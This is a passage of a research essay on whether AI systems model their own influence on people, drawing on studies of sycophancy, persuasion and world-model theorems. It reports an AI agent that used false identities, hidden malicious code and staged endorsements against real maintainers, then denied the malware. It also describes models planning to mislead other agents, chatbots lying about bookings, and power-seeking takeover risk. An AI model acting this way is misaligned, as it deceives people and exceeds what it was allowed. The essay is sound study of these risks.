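Here h is the list of numbers that represents the message at one layer of the network, and v and b are fitted. The list v gives the direction in which the internal numbers move as the assumption gets stronger. While the model wrote its reply, the researchers added a multiple of v to its internal state to strengthen the assumption, or subtracted one to weaken it. They did not change the user's message.

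Strengthening a model's assumption that the user wanted something like support or validation made its replies more validating and more evasive. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise. Unexpectedly, models steered towards "wants objectivity" hedged more. Steering had little effect on sycophancy about facts, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

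This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the internal state changed the replies. But Cheng and colleagues don't claim to have located a belief about the user. The direction v may also capture something that accompanies the assumption, such as the wording of distressed messages.

They also suggest that the assumptions arise because models learn from conversations between people, and people may want something different from a machine. For a set of questions written to seek reassurance indirectly, 94% of participants' answers named comfort or reassurance as what the asker wanted from another person, compared with 58% when participants imagined asking an AI system. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which may account for some of the gap, though a second task with closely matched wording found a difference in the same direction. If the explanation is right,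 a model can flatter people by reproducing a pattern from human conversation, without predicting how the flattery will affect them.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the scoring on eight long transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in conversations with chatbots. The assumptions linked to sycophancy grew stronger as the conversations went on when GPT-4o and Gemini were the scorers, but not when the larger Llama model was. The rising scores may be accurate, since the users may have sought more and more support.

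### Changing what a model expects of people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed a model's expectations about its users in general. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use chatbots. Each copy's documents covered the same tasks but gave users different motives. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit others. Two more sets described users who pursued their own legitimate interests and users who simply wanted to get the task done.

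The copy that had read about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. In one case, it said the user was using a task "as a tool for emotional leverage". It was also more likely to judge that people asking for advice wanted validation and less likely to judge that they wanted objectivity. Yet it was the least sycophantic copy on all three measures, although on Cheng and colleagues' account it should have flattered people more. A second open model, OLMo, also became the least validating and the least ready to accept users' premises after the same training.

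A model that assumes someone wants validation therefore won't necessarily flatter them. It may do so if it regards the wish as innocent, but refuse if it regards the wish as a ploy. The two experiments are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues shifted one direction at a time while Kumar and colleagues' training changed many expectations together. But a developer who weakens one assumption can't be sure of the result without knowing what else the model assumes about the user.

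### Profiles and memories

Many chatbots now store notes about their users and add them to later conversations. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how these memories affect a model's independence, using 1,700 questions built from long conversations involving 20 people. Some questions contained a factual error related to the user's interests, and others took an exaggerated position on a moral issue. A language model scored the replies from 0 for complete agreement to 100 for complete resistance. The table compares each model's scores without memory and with four memory systems.

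| Model | Factual errors, no memory | Factual errors, with memory | Moral claims, no memory | Moral claims, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 38–44 | 83 | 43–51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 56–62 | 88 | 56–67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 52–60 | 94 | 50–60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 41–57 | 92 | 55–61 |

Resistance fell with every memory system in every model. Hu and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input. After adjusting for length, they found that the models gave the stored notes more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The memory systems also supplied notes unrelated to the question. The models are older and the questions were written to invite agreement, so the drop in resistance may be smaller in ordinary use.

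*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a test of 14 models. Each message came from an invented person and was written to draw the model's agreement. The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a reply endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The rate rose by about seven percentage points when they put a matching profile of the person directly before the message.

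An earlier conversation with the user also raised the rate, as did a conversation with somebody else. A long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the increase therefore can't depend on an accurate picture of the user. A model may become more agreeable whenever the preceding text is personal and conversational, or it may attribute the other person's traits to the user.

### A picture of the user without a picture of the effect

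All nine of Cheng and colleagues' assumptions describe the user or what the user knows, rather than how a reply will affect the user. The memory experiments also add information about users and measure agreement. These studies are good evidence that user models influence replies, but none shows a language model representing its own effect on the user. A learned link between "this person wants reassurance" and reassuring replies could produce the same results.

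In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a model had to predict how another player would respond to the model's own action. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to the other player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. In a separate question, the researchers asked how much the model expected back if it sent the full $10.

The models' predictions didn't always match their choices. In one version of the test, the other player was described as a regular user of AI assistants with a record of ten generous exchanges. The copy trained on helpful users and the copy trained on exploitative ones both expected about $15 back, so both should have gained by sending everything. The copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, and the other sent $3.70. A model can evidently make a forecast on request without acting on it. The other player was only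 a description, so the test didn't measure influence on people.

In another simulation, one copy trained on exploitative users shared a limited resource with four other AI agents. In all 15 groups, the copy wrote privately during the first month that it would mislead the others, and the resource ran out before the simulation's 12 months ended. This looks like planned influence, but its targets were other language models.

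Researchers could adapt Cheng and colleagues' method to test whether a model represents its influence on a user. They could ask the model how much more confident a user would become after each of two replies, fit a direction in its activations to those scores, and see whether steering along that direction changes which reply the model gives. Both replies would have to go to the same user, to distinguish a representation of influence from a representation of the user.

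### Persuasion on request

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to change people's minds, which the sycophancy experiments did not do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. Participants never learned whether their partner was human.

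The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. Some were selected through a tournament of 1,154 people. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten proposals and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, shifted people's views by about 13 points compared with the control group. The table gives the figures for humans, in points.

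| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same study, and the other rows use AI's average across three studies. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It didn't significantly improve their results.

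In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. The study tested the effects of a single conversation, not repeated ones.

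### Tailoring or sheer quantity

An AI system might persuade people because it understands them well or because it offers more facts than a human can type. In the first experiment, AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The estimated difference in attitude change between these systems and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the unrestricted systems had outperformed the debaters because they modeled each person better, the restricted systems should have kept some of that lead, since the limit didn't make them worse at modeling people. But a shorter message also leaves less room to adapt an argument to its reader, so the test is not conclusive.

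The content of the conversations supports this. AI systems made about 37 checkable claims in each unrestricted conversation and about 12 under the limit. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders, though the confidence intervals allow a gap of up to about three points in either direction. The experiment didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so something else about long messages might still matter.

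Human persuaders also reported their methods. Conversations in which they relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those based on facts. This is weak evidence against the value of tailoring, although people may describe their own methods inaccurately.

None of these comparisons measures personalisation directly, because the trial didn't vary what the AI systems knew about each person. A persuader can also learn a good deal about someone from their messages during the conversation. But the trial does show that AI's lead over experts doesn't require special skill at modelling individuals. A fixed habit of supplying many relevant facts could account for most of that lead.

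The researchers' prompt told the models to persuade by providing information, because the researchers' earlier study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in 2025, had found this to be the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. The researchers had therefore selected the strategy by its results on earlier participants, as an outer loop would. The models still had to choose facts and answer objections, but their success doesn't show that they predicted how each person would respond.

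The findings on information may not extend to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their other work, in which conversations full of information were less effective at moving people to political action. For the donation experiment, they therefore told Claude to explain concretely what a gift would achieve. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the survey, including some that the prompt hadn't asked for, such as getting people to make specific plans. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

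### Persuading people of falsehoods

The methods used to solicit donations to a children's charity can also serve harmful ends. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments reported in 2026 in which AI systems persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs or to buy things. Their own trial suggests how people could come to believe false claims without noticing. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to feeling that they had learned a lot.

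A model can cause this harm without planning to deceive. If it has learned or been told to produce many claims, some will be false, and the false ones will persuade as well as the true ones. Some models in the trial were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such long conversations are hard to arrange elsewhere, and that friends, doctors or others the listener already trusts might do better than strangers. The trial is therefore strong evidence of what AI systems can do once someone is listening, but weaker evidence of how often people will listen.

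### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive people during a test that was not about persuasion. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own and can use tools such as a web browser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on security puzzles set in simulated computer networks, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Most of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one agent took the most serious ones in a single sustained effort.

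That agent found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the puzzle. It looked up the project's two maintainers and proposed a change that contained hidden malicious code. To press one of them to accept the change, it emailed both under invented names and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer.

When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. The second account wrote that it had checked the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it for its independent verification. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026), the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new version and claimed to have corrected a mistake. It considered returning under a new identity.

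The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

### What the agent wrote about its audience

In *Incident Report*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed a diagram from AISI's technical paper that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. Before the second account posted its endorsement, the agent wrote that it would wait a few minutes after its own denial "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent's stated reason for the delay was a prediction about how people would interpret the endorsement. This fits the definition of planned influence more closely than anything in the sycophancy experiments.

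The scratchpad tests by Williams and colleagues showed that written reasoning can be misleading, and the published account of this agent's reasoning is a summary. However, the agent's behaviour supports that account. An endorsement from a second account, followed by thanks from the first, is useful only if readers think the accounts belong to two different people. Still, descriptions of fake reviews are common in the kind of text that language models learn from, so the agent could have been following a familiar pattern that included the reason it gave.

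According to AISI, the evidence is mixed on whether the agent thought its targets were real. iTnews quotes a passage in which the agent judged that the website was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have concluded that the maintainers were part of the test. What the agent believed affects how much intent to harm one can attribute to it. It matters less for whether the agent predicted human reactions, since someone can plan to fool a character in a game.

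Nobody had told the agent to deceive people or forbidden it to. AISI attributes the deception to persistence on a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the puzzle within its intended limits, but agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had what they needed. Influencing the maintainer was a means to solving the puzzle, and the maintainer's opinion was not itself scored.

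AISI tested a finished model, so its investigation can't show what Mythos 5's training had rewarded. If that training favoured deception on similar tasks, the agent's plan may be partly a product of selection. Anthropic said it planned its own assessment of the transcripts, and AISI said it intended to have the evaluation organisation METR carry out an independent review.

Outside experts disagreed about what the incident meant. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, compares it to older systems that found unintended shortcuts to a goal, and emphasises the role of the people who gave the agents such tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a research organisation, stresses that agents from several developers have repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when those looked useful. Mitchell's point explains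 why the agent attacked something better than it explains why an agent set to break into a simulated network ended up writing to strangers under false names.

### What planning could add

A planner can, in principle, influence someone it has never practised on. The agent attempted this, since the published record gives no sign of earlier dealings with the maintainers. The AI persuaders succeeded with strangers, and they outperformed humans even in participants' first sessions. But a system can also influence strangers without planning if it has learned from similar people. For example, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings met a new simulated user in each conversation. To show that planning made the difference, researchers would have to know that a model had never practised on similar people, which is hard to establish because a language model's training data are so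 vast and varied.

Planning could also let a system combine several steps that are of little use separately. In AISI's record, one agent researched its targets, disguised a proposal, used false identities, and issued a denial that a supposed outsider endorsed. Trial and error can produce sequences too, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender needed many simulated users to learn its strategy. The agent assembled its sequence within a single run and added the false endorsement after one public warning. This is the clearest evidence so far of an advantage from planning, though it comes from one failed attempt.

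It is still an inference that models can invent new tactics. AISI calls the behaviour novel mainly in the sense that its testers hadn't seen a model do such things to real people. Fraudsters have long used false names, fake reviewers and deceptive emails, and the persuasion trials used a strategy that researchers had already tested. As in the headline example, a planner could assess an untried tactic only if its predictions hold for the new case.

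The evidence also doesn't show that planning makes influence more successful. The largest measured effects came from conversations in which supplying facts may have been enough, while the most visibly planned attempt persuaded nobody to accept the code. But nobody has compared the two approaches on the same people, and a failed attempt on alert software developers is weak evidence about less wary targets. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

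## Whether skilled influence requires an internal model of it

Any system that influences people well enough might need to contain a model of how it does so, however it was trained. The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were right, blind selection for influence would eventually produce a system that models its own effects on people, as a planner does.

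The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as orderly as possible must always respond to the same situation in the same way. A controller that takes the same action in every situation also meets this condition, so a recommender that always shows headline B would count as a model of its readers. Two newer theorems place stricter requirements on the system and prove a stronger conclusion.

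### Agents that cope with changed worlds

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score U. Its environment is a causal network, which has arrows from causes to effects and gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes. A shift, σ, changes the environment by intervening on some of these variables. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without retraining. Its regret is at most δ if, for every shift,

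E[U under the agent's policy for σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ.

The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world. An observer who knows how such an agent would act under every mixture of simple interventions can reconstruct the part of the network that affects the score, with an error of

|P′(v | c) − P(v | c)| ≤ γ(δ).

Here P is the true probability that a variable equals v when its direct causes equal c, and P′ is the reconstructed probability. The bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ for small δ. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a policy with low regret for any such shift.

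The proof recovers probabilities from the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly guessing whether a reader will click, and the reader clicks with probability 0.8. An observer asks what the forecaster would guess if a fault blocked the click with probability q. The chance of a click is then 0.8(1 − q), so the best guess changes from "click" to "no click" at q = 0.375. The observer can calculate the original probability from this switching point alone, since 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The observer can then repeat the procedure with the article's topic fixed at different values to learn whether the topic affects clicks, and by how much.

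However, the proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is true of the forecaster but not of a recommender that changes its readers. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions affect their environment.

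### Agents that can pursue many goals

The 2025 theorem includes the agent's influence in its setup. It keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. These probabilities never change over time. The agent can see the current state, and it can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

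Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when n = 10 and at most 0.07 when n = 100. So an agent that can carry out long sequences must have learned a lot about what its actions do, even if it often fails.

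This proof also relies on a switch. Suppose that headline B makes a bored reader keen with probability 0.3, and that keen readers can become bored again. An observer gives the agent a choice between two goals for the next ten times it shows B to the bored reader. One goal is for the reader to become keen at most r times, and the other is for this to happen more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The reader has a 38% chance of becoming keen at most twice and a 65% chance of becoming keen at most three times. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r = 2 and "at most r" when r = 3. From this switch alone, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 showings, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

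By contrast, an agent whose goals must be reached immediately after its first action needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals gives no useful bound on any transition probability. In the headline example, knowing that A is more likely to be clicked than B today doesn't reveal the chance of a click on either, or how a week of B would affect the reader. A myopic learner may store more than this, but it doesn't need to in order to succeed.

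Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. This matters for recommenders, which can't see users' opinions. For random policies, the proof requires δ to be below ½. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two goals and then pursued the chosen one perfectly would reveal nothing by its choice, but would always achieve at least half of the best success rate.

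### A recommender built for one platform

A recommender trained to raise clicks on one platform doesn't meet these assumptions, first because it has a single goal. If it is built to maximise clicks over ten mornings and shows headline B, an observer learns only that B brings in more than the five clicks A would have earned. If it could be told to maximise clicks over any number of mornings, it would switch from A to B when the number rose from five to six, which would reveal when B overtakes A. The theorem requires many such choices, and an ordinary recommender makes only one.

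Second, the 2024 theorem requires the agent to make good decisions after each change it is told about, including changes to things it can't observe. The recommender usually has no input through which it could be told that people now respond differently.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is also doubtful for people. In the headline example, the reader's taste for B only rises. A person who has lost trust in a news source, or adopted a new political identity, may never return to their earlier state. The 2025 proof relies on repeating the same transition many times, which is impossible if the first success permanently changes the person.

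The theorems therefore don't imply that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, which learned to polarise its users, had a model of polarisation. It was skilled at one task with one kind of population, and its stored values were enough for that. But a system that doesn't meet the theorems' assumptions may still have a model, such as one it learned from text before anyone used it to rank posts.

Language models come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions because they accept new goals as instructions and can read descriptions of changed circumstances. Nobody has measured how close they come to the best possible performance across a wide range of goals that involve influencing people, so the theorems can't yet establish how accurately these systems must model people. The theorems do support the claim that a system can't be good at many kinds of influence, in many changed conditions, without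 having learned how its actions affect people, although it can be very good at one kind without such a model.

### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Its main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the two movement probabilities were swapped, choosing right would succeed only 30% of the time. The mouse counts as an agent under this definition because it would choose left if it knew about the swap.

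Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about the change through repeated trials, so a simple learner can be an agent. A fixed policy generally isn't one, because it wouldn't change if its actions had different effects. But the training process that produced the policy is an agent if it would have produced a different policy had those effects been different. They treat thermostats similarly. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one.

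In the headline example, a recommender that always shows B is not an agent, but the outer loop that chose it is, because the loop would have kept A if readers had not grown to like B. The definition therefore attributes the influence to the selection process, and Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They propose this kind of adaptation, in which a different effect would have led to a different choice, as a test of whether influence is directed at a goal or incidental. The test separates credited influence from uncredited influence but not from planned influence, since both the mouse that learns from falls and a mouse that reasons about ice would pass.

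Under this definition, there is also a problem with Everitt and colleagues' remedy for manipulative recommenders, which is to reward them for the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. If developers train that model on past clicks, its predictions may reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. If people had reacted differently, the model would have made different predictions, and the recommender would have learned a different policy. The recommender would then be influencing users in a goal-directed way by Kenton and colleagues' test, although the original diagram shows no incentive to do so.

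The result depends on which parts of a system an analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a design in which a critic predicts rewards and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will find no incentive to influence the world, because the critic is scored on the accuracy of its predictions. The critic and actor together do have that incentive. An inspection of a feed's ranking model could miss an incentive in the same way if it left out the people and tests that choose between versions of the model.

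### A parasite that steers its host

Hairworms grow inside insects but must reproduce in water. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, studied a species that infects praying mantises. Water surfaces strongly reflect horizontally polarised light, which attracts infected mantises, and they jump into the water.

The attraction steers mantises toward water that won't dry up, which the worm's offspring need. At 30 sites in Japan, an average of 38% of the light reflected from permanent water was polarised, compared with 13% from temporary water. In a greenhouse with four pools, infected mantises more often entered the pools that polarised light more strongly.

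Asphalt polarises an average of 30% of light, nearly the same as permanent water. In another greenhouse experiment, infected mantises walked on asphalt more often than on three cement surfaces. Where the researchers could compare mantises on roads with those in trees, more than 80% of those on roads carried worms, compared with fewer than 20% of those in trees. They also found more than 100 dead worms in each of two years on about 500 metres of road in Osaka.

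The worm gets the mantis, which has much better eyes, to find suitable water, but nothing in this account requires the worm to represent the mantis, the light or the water. Worms whose hosts reached lasting water left more offspring, and the present worms inherited whatever produced that behaviour. This selection explains why the influence works and why it fails on roads, which were absent for most of the worms' history. A single worm resembles a fixed policy, but its lineage could adapt over generations if roads killed enough worms. Sawada and colleagues don't know whether this is happening.

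Biologists also have trouble telling whether an influence was selected for or is a side effect. *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour* (Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin, 2018) argues that most research on how parasites change behaviour can't distinguish adaptive manipulation from the ordinary effects of being ill. The hairworm is a relatively good case because the changed behaviour leads the host to the particular kind of water the worm needs. But the experiments measured how mantises behave now, so we can only infer that selection favoured the attraction.

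### Whether the policy is itself a model

A defender of the collapse argument can reply that the worm contains information about its influence. Whatever it does to the mantis's brain reflects the fact that strongly polarised light used to indicate lasting water, and the Q-learner's table reflects the fact that opposing articles make partisans click more later. On this view, "no model" means only that the system has no model it can use for new purposes.

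The two theorems give this reply some support, because they concern information in the policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy of a robust agent "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Neither proof identifies a component that describes the world, and Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. In the proof, the observer asks the questions, notes where the answers switch and calculates the probabilities. The agent doesn't have to be able to do any of this.

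The reply is right that selection stores information about influence. But calling any such information a "model" makes the word too broad to be useful, since a recommender that always shows B would then have a model consisting of the fact that B won. Unlike that record, a planner's model can be reused when the goal changes. A planner can use the same table of transition probabilities to work out how to polarise a user or how to calm one down. The Q-learner's values combine the effect of an article with the reward for clicks, so if its designers changed its goal to keeping users moderate, it would have to learn again from new users.

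Intermediate cases are possible, and some are hard to recognise from training alone. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, though nobody had built one in. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. A system selected for influence might likewise acquire a representation of people that it could use in new situations. The difference between this and planning is therefore one of degree, and depends on how many changes the stored information can cover without further learning.

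### A test by changed response

This suggests a practical test of a system: changing how a person responds to its actions, giving it information about the change, and checking whether its behaviour changes correctly before any new reward arrives. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' mouse, the system cannot learn from repeated trials in this test. The test is close to Richens and Everitt's requirement that their agents handle each announced shift without retraining.

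Suppose a system has learned to show headline B over ten mornings. Its operators now tell it that a reader's chance of clicking on B will stop rising at a different point. The chance still starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 with each showing until then, and always showing A still brings in 5.0 clicks.

| Where the chance of a click on B stops rising | Expected clicks from B | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
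| 0.8, as before | 6.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | A |
| 0.3, so it never rises | 3.0 | A |

The reader is equally likely to click on B on the first morning in all four cases. A system with information only about what the reader wants now therefore has no basis for choosing differently across the cases. A system that becomes cautious whenever it is told about a change will wrongly abandon B in the second case. Only a system that can work out the consequences of its own choices should choose correctly in all four cases that morning.

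A simple learner needs an input that can carry the new information. Kasirzadeh and Evans's Q-learner has none, so it would fail. Adding a label for each type of reader would not be enough, because the learner could memorise the best policy for each label during training. The test would have to include labels or combinations it had not seen in training, and the learner would need some way to generalise to them. If it succeeded across a wide enough range, the theorems would give a reason to attribute an approximate causal model to it.

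The pricing experiments contain a partial example. When Calvano and colleagues paired their Q-learners with unfamiliar rivals, profits collapsed and recovered only after retraining. But the learners received no signal that their rivals had changed, so their task was harder than the proposed test.

Operators can give a language model the information in words, and the change need not be real. Because the researchers stop before the person responds, they can describe an invented person and judge the model's first choice against the description. The test therefore doesn't require them to manipulate anyone. A language model does, however, call for several precautions:

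- The description must change the effect of a reply and leave the person's present wishes alone. For example, two people might enjoy praise equally, but it makes one more trusting next week and the other less so.
- Some of the effects must be unusual, with sizes that matter to the answer. Otherwise the model could rely on familiar associations from its training text.
- A control group should get equally long and personal descriptions without the relevant change, since personal notes alone can make a model more agreeable.
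- The conversation must contain no earlier results from the same person, because a model can learn from those without retraining.

The model also needs a goal that the influence would serve. In the pricing market, researchers could tell one seller that its rival will keep charging $1.92 whatever happens. A seller that kept its price high only because it predicted retaliation should then undercut the rival at once. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a model's notes with one sentence about price wars, and the model changed its next price before any new profit came in. But their sentence recommended a strategy, whereas the proposed test would state a fact about the rival and leave the model to work out the strategy.

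A pass would show that the model can plan influence of the tested kind, but not that it planned its earlier behaviour, which training might have favoured even if the model never predicted its effects. If the model fails, it may have misread the description, been unwilling to influence the person, or been unable to predict the effect. Asking it separately what each reply would do could help distinguish these causes, since Kumar and colleagues' models didn't always act on their own predictions.

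## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards fit

The table compares the main cases, from systems that learn only from scores to language models that reason in words. Pricing algorithms influence rival sellers but harm buyers, so their entry in the third column refers to a model of the rival.

| Case | Reward and horizon | Model of the person | Representation of its own influence | Harm | Evidence |
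|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of hospital deaths | Accuracy, one patient at a time | Yes | No | Doctors withdraw treatment that might have worked | Theoretical |
| Click predictor with an outer loop | Current click, then accuracy every ten steps | Yes | No | Readers' interests drift | Simulated |
| Long-horizon recommender | Engagement over many steps | Yes, supplied | No | Users lose their original tastes | Simulated |
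| Polarising Q-learner | Clicks over 30 recommendations | Crude | No | Partisans become more partisan | Simulated |
| Social media feeds | Mostly immediate engagement, longer in some A/B tests | Yes | Unknown | Small shifts in attitudes | Field experiments |
| Q-learners that set prices | Discounted future profit | No | No | Buyers pay more | Simulated |
| GPT-4 sellers | No training on profit, but instructions to maximise it | General knowledge | In some written plans | Buyers pay more | Simulated |
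| Chatbots trained on simulated ratings | Ratings over one or two turns | Yes | Not shown | Encouragement of drug use, lies about bookings | Simulated users |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings among other signals, then an A/B test | Probably | Unknown | Flattery, support for anger and impulsive acts | Field, from OpenAI's account |
| AI persuaders | Instructions to persuade in one conversation | Not measured | Not shown | Mostly temporary changes of opinion | Experiments with people |
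| Mythos 5 agent | Training reward unknown, one attempt at a puzzle | Some research on its targets | Apparently | Attempted deception, no known damage | One live incident |

In most of these cases, people's behaviour produces the score, the system can change those people, and some process repeatedly selects whatever scores well. These conditions were enough for several systems to cause harm without modelling their own influence. The hospital predictor can cause harm under fewer conditions, because the harm plays no part in how it is selected. The Mythos 5 agent is a different exception, because the people it tried to deceive didn't score it.

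None of the cases is a catastrophe, and the evidence is strongest for the smallest harms. Large field experiments found slight changes in attitudes, while the evidence for the most alarming behaviour comes from simulated users or a single incident.

The cases differ most in how many trials they took. Q-learners needed far more trials than GPT-4 did to reach high prices, and only the Mythos 5 agent assembled a sequence of deceptive steps within one run. Precise targeting didn't require planning, because the chatbots that singled out 2% of users needed only ratings and notes about users.

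The cases also differ in what happens when someone objects. GPT-4o did nothing to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. The Mythos 5 agent responded to a public warning with more deception. Selection can also get around a safeguard, but only through further training, as happened with the booking chatbot after a filter removed its lies.

### The case that catastrophe needs planning

Someone could accept all of this and still hold that unplanned influence causes only lesser harms. Carlsmith (2021) makes the best-developed argument for this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines the risk that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. He put that risk at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

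The systems that concern Carlsmith outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion. They also engage in agentic planning, which means they use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Finally, they have strategic awareness, which means their model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. Strategic awareness also requires more than planned influence, since a system could predict how one person will react to a message without understanding power in general.

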